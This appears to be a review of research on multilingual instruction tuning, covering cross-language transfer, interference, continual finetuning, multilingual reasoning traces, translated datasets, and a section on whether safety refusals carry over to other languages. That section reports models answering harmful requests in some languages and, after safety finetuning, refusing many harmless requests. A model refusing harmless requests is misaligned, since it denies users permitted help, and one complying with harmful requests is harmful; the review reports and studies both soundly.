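Dhaliwal and colleagues varied the number of languages and kept the amount of data in each constant, while Shimabucoro and colleagues varied the amount of data in a fixed set of languages. They trained on 10,000 English examples and added between 0 and 5,000 in each of four other languages (Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese). They tested the models in these four languages and in Arabic, Korean and Portuguese, which had no training examples. They used Llama 3.1 8B and the 7-billion and 35-billion-parameter versions of Aya 23, a multilingual model family from Cohere.

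The three tasks were summarising news articles, following general instructions and solving arithmetic problems. GPT-4o rated the answers to general instructions from 1 to 5, and an answer in the wrong language automatically got a 1. Arithmetic shows the effect of model size most clearly. These are average accuracies on MGSM across all eight languages, including English:

| Examples per added language | 0 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
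|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 40% | 40% | 39% | 40% |
| Aya 23 7B | 25% | 32% | 37% | 38% | 41% |
| Aya 23 35B | 62% | 64% | 66% | 64% | 64% |

A hundred examples per language were enough to double Llama's average accuracy. Its accuracy in Portuguese rose from 20% to 54% without any Portuguese data. This seems similar to Shaham and colleagues' earlier finding about 40 examples, although Llama had less multilingual pretraining than their model and was tested on a task with fixed answers. The smaller Aya model kept improving up to 5,000 examples, while the larger one had little left to gain after training on English alone.

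For general instructions and summaries, the smaller Aya model stopped improving at about 400 examples per language. Shimabucoro and colleagues estimate that arithmetic needed roughly 13 times as much data to reach its peak. Adding the other languages did not hurt performance in English. English arithmetic accuracy rose from 50% with no added data to 56% with the full amount on the smaller Aya model, and from 76% to 79% on the larger.

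Shimabucoro and colleagues' results also help to separate transfer from the effect of training on a language directly. With 400 examples per language, the smaller Aya model's average rating for general instructions rose from 3.62 to 3.90 in the four trained languages and from 3.49 to 3.75 in the three others. These gains are almost equal, so nearly all of the benefit transferred. Shimabucoro and colleagues stress that the languages without training data never caught up with the others, but most of that gap must reflect the languages themselves, because it was already there after English-only training, when none of the seven had any data.

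In arithmetic, by contrast, training on 5,000 examples per language doubled accuracy from 23% to 46% in the trained languages but raised it only from 20% to 29% in the others. Part of the difference comes from Korean, an untrained language, where accuracy fell by almost half between 2,000 and 5,000 examples. Similar drops occur elsewhere in the results. Spanish was a trained language, yet its accuracy on the 35-billion-parameter model fell from 67% to 44% over the same range. Because of these drops, the averages are more trustworthy than the scores for single languages.

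The choice of which languages to add may also matter. In further runs on the smaller Aya model, Shimabucoro and colleagues added either Spanish and French or Japanese and Chinese. For instructions and summaries, languages with non-Latin scripts needed data in such scripts to improve much. For arithmetic, they suggest that Latin-script data may work better, but the difference in peak averages was only 0.8 points. Japanese reached 32% with the Japanese and Chinese data and 22% with the Spanish and French data, so that suggestion is a poor guide for a developer who cares about Japanese.

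### Interference in small models

Adding languages lowered performance in one part of the 220-run study. On API calling, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved until the mixture had four languages (when tested in high-resource languages) or five (in low-resource ones), then declined slightly. The larger Qwen3 models did not decline on this task, and the small one did not decline on arithmetic.

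Researchers have long known of a similar effect in pretraining, which they call the curse of multilinguality. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) gives the usual explanation. Languages share most of a model's parameters, which is why training in one can help another, but each also needs some of its own, so adding languages uses up the model's capacity. Small models run out sooner, and very large ones may show no loss.

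*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) attributes the curse of multilinguality to limited model capacity and to mixtures that give too much weight to languages with poor data, rather than to the number of languages itself. Poor data probably doesn't explain the small Qwen3 model's decline, because four of the five languages that appeared only in training and filled out the larger mixtures were French, German, Russian and Chinese. Limited capacity fits better, although the decline is slight and was seen in only one small model on one task.

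Tasks can compete for capacity, as languages can. When Shimabucoro and colleagues trained the smaller Aya model on summaries, instructions and arithmetic together, its best average in arithmetic was 34%, compared with 41% when it trained on arithmetic alone. Its scores with the mixed data also varied widely between runs. The 35-billion-parameter model reached 69% with the mixed data, slightly above its best arithmetic-only average of 66%, even though the mix contained less arithmetic. Developers normally train one model on many tasks, so interference in small models may be greater in practice than single-task experiments suggest.

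### Fifty-two languages on one model

*How Many Languages Make Good Multilingual Instruction Tuning?* (Ji and Chen, 2024) covers the widest range of languages. Ji and Chen finetuned the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM 52 times on Bactrian-X, which contains the same instructions in 52 languages. The first run used only English, the second used English and Chinese, and each later run added one more language in alphabetical order.

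Average accuracy rose with the number of languages on two of three multiple-choice tests of commonsense reasoning, with diminishing returns, and fluctuated on the third. Accuracy dropped sharply on all three tests for the model that added Korean, although its training had converged normally. Because Ji and Chen added languages in only one order, they could not tell whether Korean itself caused the drop or that run went wrong. Dhaliwal and colleagues tried several combinations of languages for most mixture sizes, partly to avoid this problem.

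English and Chinese showed no obvious gain from the extra languages, and on two of the tests Chinese did worse than before any finetuning. Among languages missing from BLOOM's pretraining, Estonian, Italian and Thai improved as soon as they were added to the finetuning data, but Turkish did not. Haitian and Basque, which were in the pretraining data but never in the finetuning data, improved with finetuning in general but hardly benefited from more languages. Quechua was in neither, and its accuracy stayed close to the base model's throughout.

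Ji and Chen also tested whether related languages help one another. For each test language, they added up its similarity to every language in the training set and compared the total with accuracy. Similarity based on language family gave the strongest correlations, up to 0.96 for Swahili on one test, compared with 0.56 for the number of languages. But the total includes the language's similarity to itself. Swahili has few relatives in the dataset, so its total probably jumps mainly when Swahili is added to the training set, and the correlation may largely reflect the effect of training on Swahili itself.

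With the same model and dataset, Soykan and Şahin saw a peak at 13 to 14 languages, possibly because they fixed the total number of examples, which left fewer for each language as languages were added. Ji and Chen gave every language its full share, so 52 languages meant 52 times as much data as one. They also used more processors for the larger mixtures, so each weight update covered up to five times as many examples.

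### Adding the other languages afterwards

Companies often release a finished model but keep its English finetuning data private, so developers who want to add languages must train the finished model further. This risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during later training.

Aggarwal, Damle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Two-Phase Continual Instruction Fine-tuning for Multilingual Adaptation in Large Language Models*, studied when this happens. They started from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B finetuned on English data and trained them again on MultiAlpaca, which covers 11 other languages. Some of the starting models had learned from Alpaca, the English set whose seed tasks MultiAlpaca translates. The others were the "Instruct" models that Mistral and Meta had released. The table gives average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after the multilingual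 phase:

| Starting model | English before | English after | Other languages before | Other languages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, tuned on Alpaca | 0.343 | 0.371 | 0.238 | 0.338 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned on Alpaca | 0.247 | 0.265 | 0.397 | 0.427 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.449 | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.302 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.372 | 0.178 | 0.405 | 0.301 |

In English, the second phase slightly improved both models tuned on Alpaca but made both Instruct models much worse. Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 0.735 to 0.182 on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model followed instructions. The model even got worse in the other languages.

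Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to a mismatch between the instructions in the two phases. They turned 500 random samples from each dataset into vectors with a language-independent encoder, averaged them and multiplied the averages to get a similarity score. Alpaca and MultiAlpaca scored 0.924. Mistral's data is private, so they used the Instruct model's answers to a standard test instead, which scored 0.746 against MultiAlpaca. The Instruct models' internal representations also shifted much further during the second phase. A second pair of matching datasets, OpenOrca and a multilingual counterpart, showed the same pattern.

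Another possible explanation is that the Instruct models had more performance to lose, since they had been through far more elaborate training and mostly scored higher at the start. Only Instruct models declined in these comparisons, so dissimilar data and a stronger starting point always occurred together.

*What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study of reasoning models, supports this alternative. Li and colleagues further trained a finished 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on worked solutions to mathematics problems in six languages, and its English accuracy fell from 86.2% to 74.1%. A control model trained only on English solutions fell almost as far, to 74.5%, with less than a quarter as much data. Li and colleagues suspect that the new examples overwrote part of Qwen's extensive mathematical training. A developer who sees English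 scores fall after multilingual training needs an English-only control to tell whether the added languages caused the drop.

Mixing some English into the second phase recovered most of the lost English performance. When Aggarwal and colleagues added English examples in the same style, equal to 10% of MultiAlpaca, the Instruct models scored 0.404 (Mistral) and 0.345 (Llama) in English. Freezing some layers gave mixed results.

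They also compared training in two phases with training on a single mixture of Alpaca and MultiAlpaca, and report that two phases gave better models overall. This is true of the combined averages, but for Llama the single mixture was better in English (0.335 against 0.265) and much worse in the other languages (0.289 against 0.427).

### Reasoning in the user's language

Many current models write a long chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. They tend to write it in English even when the question is in another language, so a user who doesn't read English can't check it. Collecting traces in many languages is expensive because one trace may be tens of thousands of tokens long.

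Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, tested how little of this data is enough. They started from Tiny Aya, a base model from Cohere with 3.35 billion parameters and support for more than 70 languages, and trained it on three kinds of data at once:

| Data | Approximate size | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| English reasoning | 2.2 million examples | 1 |
| Machine-translated reasoning | 286,000 examples | 44 |
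| Ordinary instructions and answers, without reasoning | 4.9 million examples | 67 |

Before translating, they removed problems that depend on English wording, such as requests for an exact number of words. They describe the translated data as under 5,000 examples per language. This is roughly right for 39 of the 44 languages, which have 2,900 to 5,800 each, but the final model used 21,000 to 26,000 examples for each of the other five (Arabic, French, German, Japanese and Korean).

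On each of six tests, the finished model reasoned in the language of the question at least 93.8% of the time, averaged across non-English languages. Mofakhami and colleagues also tested a second model whose reasoning data was entirely in English. Outside English, the multilingual model scored at most two to three points lower than this second model on five of the tests. The gap was larger on PolyMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, where the multilingual model scored 11.1% and the second model 18.6%. Both were far behind Qwen3.5-4B, which scored about 40% while reasoning almost entirely in English. Mofakhami and colleagues attribute much of that difference to their model's lack of reinforcement learning.

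Writing the first words of a reasoning trace in another language can push a model that reasons in English to continue in that language. This made Qwen3.5-4B reason in the right language most of the time, but its accuracy outside English fell on four of the six tests. On the group of languages with the least web text, such as Hausa and Khmer, it scored more than 25 points below Tiny Aya, a model trained much less intensively.

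In a smaller experiment with reasoning data, Mofakhami and colleagues trained ten models on English plus one language, five on English plus two languages from the same region, and one on English plus all ten. Accuracy stayed about the same throughout, but models trained on more languages reasoned more often in the right language, even when they hadn't been trained on reasoning traces in it. On MGSM, this rate rose from 14% to 35% and then to 60%, but on a test of detailed instructions it rose only from 10% to 16%. As in the study by Kew and colleagues, the added languages mainly taught the models to match the language of the question.

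Models also learn to reason in the correct language from ordinary instruction data, which is far cheaper than translated reasoning. In another set of runs, translated reasoning always made up 10% of the training mix, and instruction data replaced part of the English reasoning. In languages without reasoning traces of their own, increasing instruction data from 0% to 10% of the mix raised the share of correct-language reasoning on MGSM from 46% to 89%, and accuracy from 49% to 67%. Mofakhami and colleagues compared the models after equal numbers of training steps, so longer training can't explain the gain. Instruction data worked best at around 20% to 30% of the mix. At about 40%, the models increasingly answered without reasoning first.

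Adding more English reasoning data still raised accuracy across languages on both mathematics tests, but made almost no difference to open-ended writing. Problem-solving skill seems to come mostly from the English data and transfer to other languages, while the multilingual data determines which language the model applies it in.

Mofakhami and colleagues also found that mixing all the languages from the start worked better than adding the other languages later, in contrast to the overall result of Aggarwal and colleagues. A model that learned to reason in English first and in ten other languages afterwards lost accuracy. When it failed to reason in the user's language, it often switched to a third language, whereas the mixed model switched to English. Averaging the weights of separately trained models preserved accuracy, but the merged model reasoned mostly in English.

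Their final model's high rates of correct-language reasoning depend on an instruction at the start of the prompt to think in the prompt's language. Without it, the model may revert to English. The evaluation was automatic, so nobody checked whether the traces read naturally or were useful to speakers of those languages.

Longer traces cause further problems. After Li and colleagues trained their Qwen3 model on translated solutions, it reasoned in the requested non-English language 99.4% of the time, up from 39.8%. But the share of non-English answers that never finished rose from 4.7% to 21.1%, mostly because the model got stuck repeating itself. Reinforcement learning fixed this, but its effect on language depended on the reward. When Li and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the model finished nearly every time but went back to English, reasoning in the requested language in only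 8.7% of cases. They then gave correct answers 0.7 points, plus up to 0.3 for using the right language, and wrong answers nothing. The model then kept to the requested language 99.8% of the time, at practically the same accuracy.

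## Whether safety training carries over to other languages

Developers mostly use English examples to train models to refuse harmful requests. Early studies found that models refused less reliably in other languages, and least reliably in low-resource ones. Newer studies found the opposite pattern in several models. Adding refusals in other languages to the training data usually helps, but it can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Later finetuning on harmless data can also undo part of the safety training.

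### The early findings

*All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced XSafety, a multilingual safety test, and found that all four of the widely used models it tested gave unsafe answers more often in other languages than in English. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger gap in GPT-4. At most 2% of its relevant answers to harmful requests were harmful in nine high-resource languages, compared with 25% to 38% in low-resource languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Urdu. These percentages exclude irrelevant answers, which made up 18% to 35% of the total in the low-resource languages, so GPT-4 also often misunderstood the request.

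Results like these led to the simple claim that models are less safe in lower-resource languages. But these results are based on raw failure rates, and a high failure rate can have several causes.

### A model that separates the causes

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing. An exam score depends on both the student's ability and the difficulty of the questions, and the method estimates the two together from many students' answers. Here the language model takes the place of the student, and a safe answer counts as correct.

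In the simplest version, model j has a robustness θⱼ and prompt i has a difficulty βᵢ. The probability of a safe answer is σ(θⱼ − βᵢ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If robustness and difficulty are equal, the probability is 50%. If robustness is 2 points higher, it is 88%. Zhang and colleagues add terms for the language L:

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ × [(θⱼ + δⱼₗ) − (βᵢ + γₗ + τᵢₗ)])

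The new terms are:

- γₗ, the general difficulty of the language, which affects every model and prompt;
- τᵢₗ, the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language;
- δⱼₗ, how much more or less robust one model is in that language than in English;
- αᵢ, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

An invented example shows why the raw failure rate isn't enough. Suppose a model has a robustness of 2, and every prompt has a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. In English, the model fails 12% of the time. In Swahili, it fails 21% of the time, which could happen in three ways:

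| What differs in Swahili | Failure rate | Where the extra failures occur |
|---|---|---|
| The language is harder (γ = 0.7) | 21% | Every model, every prompt |
| This model is weaker in it (δ = −0.7) | 21% | This model, every prompt |
| One prompt in ten is far harder (τ = 7) | 21% | Every model, one prompt |

The first two cases might call for more Swahili training data, but in the third the developer should first check the translation of one prompt. Comparisons between models have a similar problem. A safer model, with a robustness of 3, would also fail 12% of the time in English if its test prompts had a difficulty of 1.

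The data alone can't determine all these terms. For example, raising γ for Swahili by one point and lowering every Swahili τ by one point leaves all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the language terms to zero in English, chose 40 "anchor" prompts that seemed about equally hard in every language, and kept τ close to zero for those prompts. They also assumed that most other gaps are small and a few are large. In simulations, their method of choosing anchors worked well when some prompts became harder in other languages and some became easier. When half the prompts became harder and none became easier, it did worse than choosing at random. The split between γ and τ is therefore less certain than the failure rates.

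### Models that are weakest in English

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four settings that control how random the output is, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered 315 harmful prompts ten times in each of ten languages, which produced 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was safe, and two people who checked a sample of 300 agreed with its judgments 93% and 97% of the time.

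Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed more often in English than in any other language, including the low-resource ones. These 22 consisted of all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Because settings of the same model behave alike, counting models is more informative than counting configurations. With one setting per model, the pattern appeared in six of 16 models.

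Grok had by far the clearest reversal, failing 22.0% of the time in English but 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Correcting for answers that seemed safe only because Grok had misunderstood the request changed these rates by less than one point. DeepSeek failed only about 3% of the time overall, and its rates differed little between languages.

On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were again weakest in English, but eight Grok configurations had dropped out of that group and eight GPT configurations had joined it. Whether a model is weakest in English therefore depends partly on the test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reversal may occur because companies balance helpfulness and safety differently, but they have not confirmed this.

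Open models also differ in whether they answer harmful prompts more often in other languages than in English. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested several on 200 harmful English prompts and on translations into 59 other languages. Olmo 3.1 32B answered none of the English prompts harmfully but 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama 3.3 70B answered more harmfully in English, at 13.0% compared with 5.3% in translation, while Qwen3.5 27B stayed at or below 0.5% in both.

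In some models, safety training still carries over poorly to low-resource languages. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), models refused harmful requests 87.9% of the time in high-resource languages, 78.9% in mid-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They often still answered harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so a general failure to follow instructions can't explain the drop. Their internal representations also distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the models often failed to refuse the harmful ones.

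A language's resource level matters a great deal for some models, but it doesn't reliably predict in which language a given model will be weakest. Developers therefore have to test each model in each language, including English.

### Uncertain answers and bad translations

In Zhang and colleagues' data, a model's ten answers to the same prompt also mixed safe and unsafe responses more often in the low-resource languages Javanese, Bengali and Swahili, and least often in English. A test that collects only one answer per prompt is therefore less reliable in the low-resource languages.

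Javanese and Swahili also had the most prompts with a large extra gap (44% and 34% of the non-anchor prompts, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages). Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these gaps, but bad translations were more common among the most extreme cases. Native speakers rated 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found 40 poor or unintelligible. The 50 prompts with the largest gaps included six severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. In several of these, the translation had lost or weakened the harmful meaning, so the models were probably answering a less harmful question than the English one.

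One English prompt accounted for seven of the 15 largest gaps, each in a different language. Correcting a few prompts could therefore change how safe a language appears on a small test, though it would not remove the general pattern.

A single robustness score per model seems reasonable for this test, because models that refused one type of harm generally refused the others. The evidence for this was weaker on XSafety. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues apply the same family of methods to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models.

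### Adding refusals in other languages

Shen and colleagues were among the first to test whether translated safety data could close the gap. They translated a safety dataset into several languages and finetuned Llama 2 7B on the combined data. These are the shares of relevant answers that were harmful:

| Llama 2 7B | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 77.4% | 80.4% |
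| After supervised finetuning | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| After further reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |

The base model was almost equally unsafe in both groups, and the gap appeared during finetuning. Shen and colleagues nevertheless attribute it to pretraining. They had balanced the languages in the finetuning data, so they argue that the model had learned too little about low-resource languages in pretraining to benefit from that data. The reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, picked the better of two answers only 49.4% of the time in low-resource languages, which is no better than chance.

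The direct test of this explanation is weak. Starting from a version of Llama 2 with more multilingual pretraining lowered the harmful rate by 2.4 points in both groups, so the gap did not change. Poor translations could also have limited learning in low-resource languages, because a small translation model produced the finetuning data.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, compared English-only and multilingual refusal training directly. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 that had lost their refusals and answered most harmful requests. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer one over the other. In this case it learned to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models answered harmfully after training:

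| Model | Refusals in training | Six high-resource languages | Six lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | English only | 1.76% | 3.29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All 12 languages | 1.06% | 5.98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | English only | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | All 12 languages | 0.17% | 0.77% |

English refusals transferred surprisingly well, given that both models had answered roughly 60% to 70% of the requests harmfully before safety training. For the 70B model, training in all 12 languages was still much better. In Slovenian, for example, it reduced harmful answers to 1.5%, compared with 19.8% after English-only training. For the 8B model, English-only training was slightly better on average, with 2.52% harmful answers against 3.52%, although the paper's summary reports that the balanced 12-language data did best for both sizes.

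The 12-language training set had 12 times as many examples as the English-only set, so part of the 70B model's advantage could come from having more data. English-only training also made the 8B model answer much less often in the user's language. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not measure needless refusals, so a model could score perfectly on their test by refusing everything.

*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) similarly found that safety data in high-resource languages alone did not reliably protect models in other languages. Its training method, which targets the safety-related parts of a model that languages share, left the rate of needless refusals close to the base model's.

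Neuwinger and colleagues measured both kinds of error. Their dataset, MSafeTemp, covers 44 languages in its training portion and pairs harmful prompts with similarly worded harmless ones, so that a model can learn to tell them apart. They finetuned several models on refusals, answers to the harmless prompts and general instructions, and then applied DPO. The table gives the results on their separate multilingual test, along with accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics in English:

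| Model and stage | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, before | 10.3% | 10.3% | 63.3% |
| After finetuning | 3.0% | 13.4% | 50.3% |
| After DPO | 1.4% | 6.3% | 51.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, before | 21.5% | 2.7% | 83.0% |
| After finetuning | 4.3% | 28.4% | 75.6% |
| After DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 15.9% | 4.5% | 84.0% |
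| After finetuning | 1.7% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| After DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 68.5% |

All three models became much safer, and safety improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those included. Finetuning also made every model refuse more harmless requests. DPO then reversed much or all of that increase, though Olmo still refused about seven times as many as it had before finetuning. All three models lost accuracy in mathematics.

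Some of the refusals counted as needless may be justified, since speakers of 11 languages agreed with 91% of the dataset's "harmful" labels but only 65% of its "harmless" ones. Llama's near-complete recovery may also be specific to this kind of prompt, because its rate of needless refusals rose from 4.6% to 24.8% on OR-Bench, a separate test. Neuwinger and colleagues compare each model with its own earlier state, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement English examples alone would have brought.

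### Losing refusals through harmless finetuning

A developer who adapts a finished model to a new language usually has no intention of changing its safety behaviour. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested whether it changes anyway. They wrote 1,000 harmless English examples with the help of a language model, translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog, and finetuned six small models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on one language at a time. Including repeated runs and other settings, they evaluated 357 models on 440 harmful requests. For the smallest model in each family, these are the shares of requests it complied with before and after finetuning:

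| Model | Finetuning language | English requests | Requests in the finetuning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | as left |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | as left |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
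| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | as left |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Finetuning on the same harmless content made Gemma far less safe and Qwen apparently safer. Qwen's improvement is probably not real, because the model also complied with fewer harmless requests, which suggests that finetuning had damaged it. Across all six models, changes in general ability did not consistently track changes in safety, so a model that scores well on a test of general ability may still refuse fewer harmful requests than it did before finetuning.

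The larger models changed less in English, but testing only in English could miss a serious problem. Gemma 3 4B generally became a little safer in English after finetuning in other languages, yet the version finetuned in Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that finetuning in other languages tends to amplify the effect seen with English. Part of this amplification comes from measuring change as a ratio, since compliance usually started lower outside English. For example, after Portuguese finetuning, Gemma 3 1B's compliance rose 3.4-fold in Portuguese and 2.4-fold in English, but by about 42 percentage points in both.

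The size of the effect also depends on how strongly finetuning changes the model. With a gentler finetuning setting, the Portuguese-tuned Gemma 3 1B complied with 36.8% of English requests instead of 72.0%. Smaller experiments with models of 8 to 14 billion parameters showed changes in similar directions.

Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) found in *Lost in Refusal* that automatic judges can exaggerate such changes. They finetuned Tiny Aya Global, a finished version of the Tiny Aya model, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. A safety classifier flagged 5.2% of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests before this finetuning and 17.9% after it, with no detectable change in English. The increase was just as large without the Korean examples, so bad Korean data can't be the main cause.

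Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one run without knowing which model had written them. All three found an increase, but only about 40% to 75% as large as the classifier's. An earlier reading by one of the researchers had found no clear increase. The classifier also flagged more of the finetuned model's answers to harmless requests, so it was probably reacting partly to a change in style.

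Adding a few refusals to the finetuning data undid much of the damage. Nikkumbh and colleagues added five copies each of 47 refusals that the original model had written in the three languages. In two runs, the flagged share in Korean fell to 6.2%, but the model refused about 15% of harmless English requests, up from 9.6% before any finetuning. The refusals came from the same benchmark as the test requests, and nobody read the new model's answers, so the benefit may be smaller in ordinary use.

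## Early translated datasets: xP3, Okapi and Bactrian-X

Between November 2022 and July 2023, translation became the usual way to supply missing languages. xP3 wrapped existing language-processing datasets in templates, and one version used machine-translated templates. Bactrian-X and Okapi followed with translations of general requests like those people send to a chatbot. The survey *Multilingual Large Language Model* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists machine translation as one of four sources of multilingual finetuning data.

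### English and translated templates

*Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced xP3, which adds 30 multilingual datasets to P3, the English template collection, for a total of 46 languages. One of these datasets contains pairs of Spanish sentences, labelled by whether they mean the same thing. In xP3, the sentences are in Spanish but the question about them is in English. In a second version, xP3mt, Google's translation system translated the question template into Spanish, so the answer becomes "Sí". Some languages have very little task variety. Twi, for example, appears only in translation tasks.

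"Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning" used xP3 to finetune two families of pretrained models. BLOOM, with up to 176 billion parameters, became BLOOMZ, and Google's mT5, with up to 13 billion, became mT0. It tested them on kinds of task that were not in the finetuning data. Training on the English-only P3 raised BLOOM's scores for completing sentences in other languages by more than 50%, and xP3 raised them further. But xP3 also contains more kinds of task than P3, and models trained on it did better even in English, so the added languages can't explain all of the improvement.

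The comparison of English and translated templates is cleaner. The table gives accuracy on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would score 33%:

| Model | Templates in training | English prompts | Machine-translated prompts | Human-translated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 176B | English | 53.0% | 37.6% | 40.4% |
| BLOOMZ 176B | English and translated | 49.0% | 41.2% | 43.9% |
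| mT0 13B | English | 48.2% | 39.3% | 45.0% |
| mT0 13B | English and translated | 51.3% | 41.7% | 46.9% |

Machine-translated templates improved results on human-translated prompts, which suggests that the models learned more than the quirks of Google's translations. But the gain was only two to four points, and both models still did best with English prompts. On three other tests, BLOOMZ's scores changed by less than two points in either direction. The translated templates did not help BLOOMZ with prompts in languages missing from its finetuning data.

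xP3 was a poor preparation for conversation because most of its answers are a single sentence or less. When Muennighoff and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter test version to translate long documents between English and French, it wrote 122 characters on average, while the reference translations averaged 1,965. Forcing it to continue for at least 768 tokens raised its translation score from 0 to 9 on a scale of 100.

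Having to write instructions in English was also a problem. Fajri Koto, who co-created Bactrian-X, explains in *Fined tuned across languages* (2023), an article from his university, MBZUAI, that a model could often summarise an Indonesian document, but the user had to ask for the summary in English.

### One example, two recipes

Alpaca, the machine-generated English set, offered more varied material than templates. One of its examples, in a copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, asks for three tips for staying healthy. The answer recommends a balanced diet, regular exercise and enough sleep. Li, Koto and colleagues (2023), in *Bactrian-X*, and Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Okapi*, turned such examples into other languages in different ways:

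| Step | Okapi | Bactrian-X |
|---|---|---|
| Collect English examples | Alpaca's 52,000, plus 106,000 new ones generated by the same method | Alpaca's 52,000, plus 15,000 from Dolly |
| Translate the instruction | ChatGPT, into 26 languages | Google Translate, into 51 languages |
| Produce the answer | ChatGPT translates the English answer | GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, answers the translated instruction |
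| Result for the health example in Tamil | The same three tips | Three tips of GPT-3.5's own choosing |
| Size | 158,000 examples per language | 67,000 per language, 3.4 million in all with English |

*Phoenix* (2023), a chatbot project from April of that year, had already used both methods, combining fully translated examples with translated instructions that GPT-3.5 answered. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human* (2023), a survey from that July, calls Okapi's approach "post-translating" and Bactrian-X's "post-answering".

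Lai and colleagues translated the answers because they expected ChatGPT to reason better and invent fewer facts in English. Translation also lets an experimenter change the language of the training data while keeping its content the same. But any mistake in an English answer appears in 26 more languages, and the translation can add errors and translationese. The prompt asked ChatGPT to make the text natural for native speakers and to leave programming code unchanged, but nobody reports checking whether it did.

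Li and colleagues translated only the instructions, for about $10,000, and generated the answers in each language, for $3,000. They did this to limit translationese and answers in a foreign style, and to avoid the cost of translating the answers. To limit translationese further, they computed the loss only on the answers.

Generating a new answer also works better than translating the existing one when the instruction specifies a language. One Alpaca example, which *sPhinX* (2024) reproduces, asks for the French equivalent of "Wishing you good luck". Translating every field into Hindi turns the French answer into Hindi, so it no longer follows the instruction. A model that answers the Hindi instruction directly can still reply in French.

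The main risk is that the model that generates the answers may write the language badly. Li and colleagues had native speakers rate GPT-3.5's answers in six languages for fluency and informativeness, on a scale from A to D. In Arabic, Indonesian and Chinese, more than 80% of the ratings were A or B. In Tamil and Burmese, a significant share were C or D. Answers may therefore not sound native in the languages that most need new data. Using a better model reduces this risk, and *Polyglot Teachers* (2026) compares models as generators of training data.

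Li and colleagues used a weaker check for the instructions, translating 100 per language back into English with Google Translate and comparing the results with the originals. The average score was 48 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping words and phrases that runs from 0 to 100, and the lowest was 28, for Mongolian. A high score suggests that the translation kept the meaning, but the check can miss unnatural phrasing, because an awkward Mongolian sentence can still translate back into good English.

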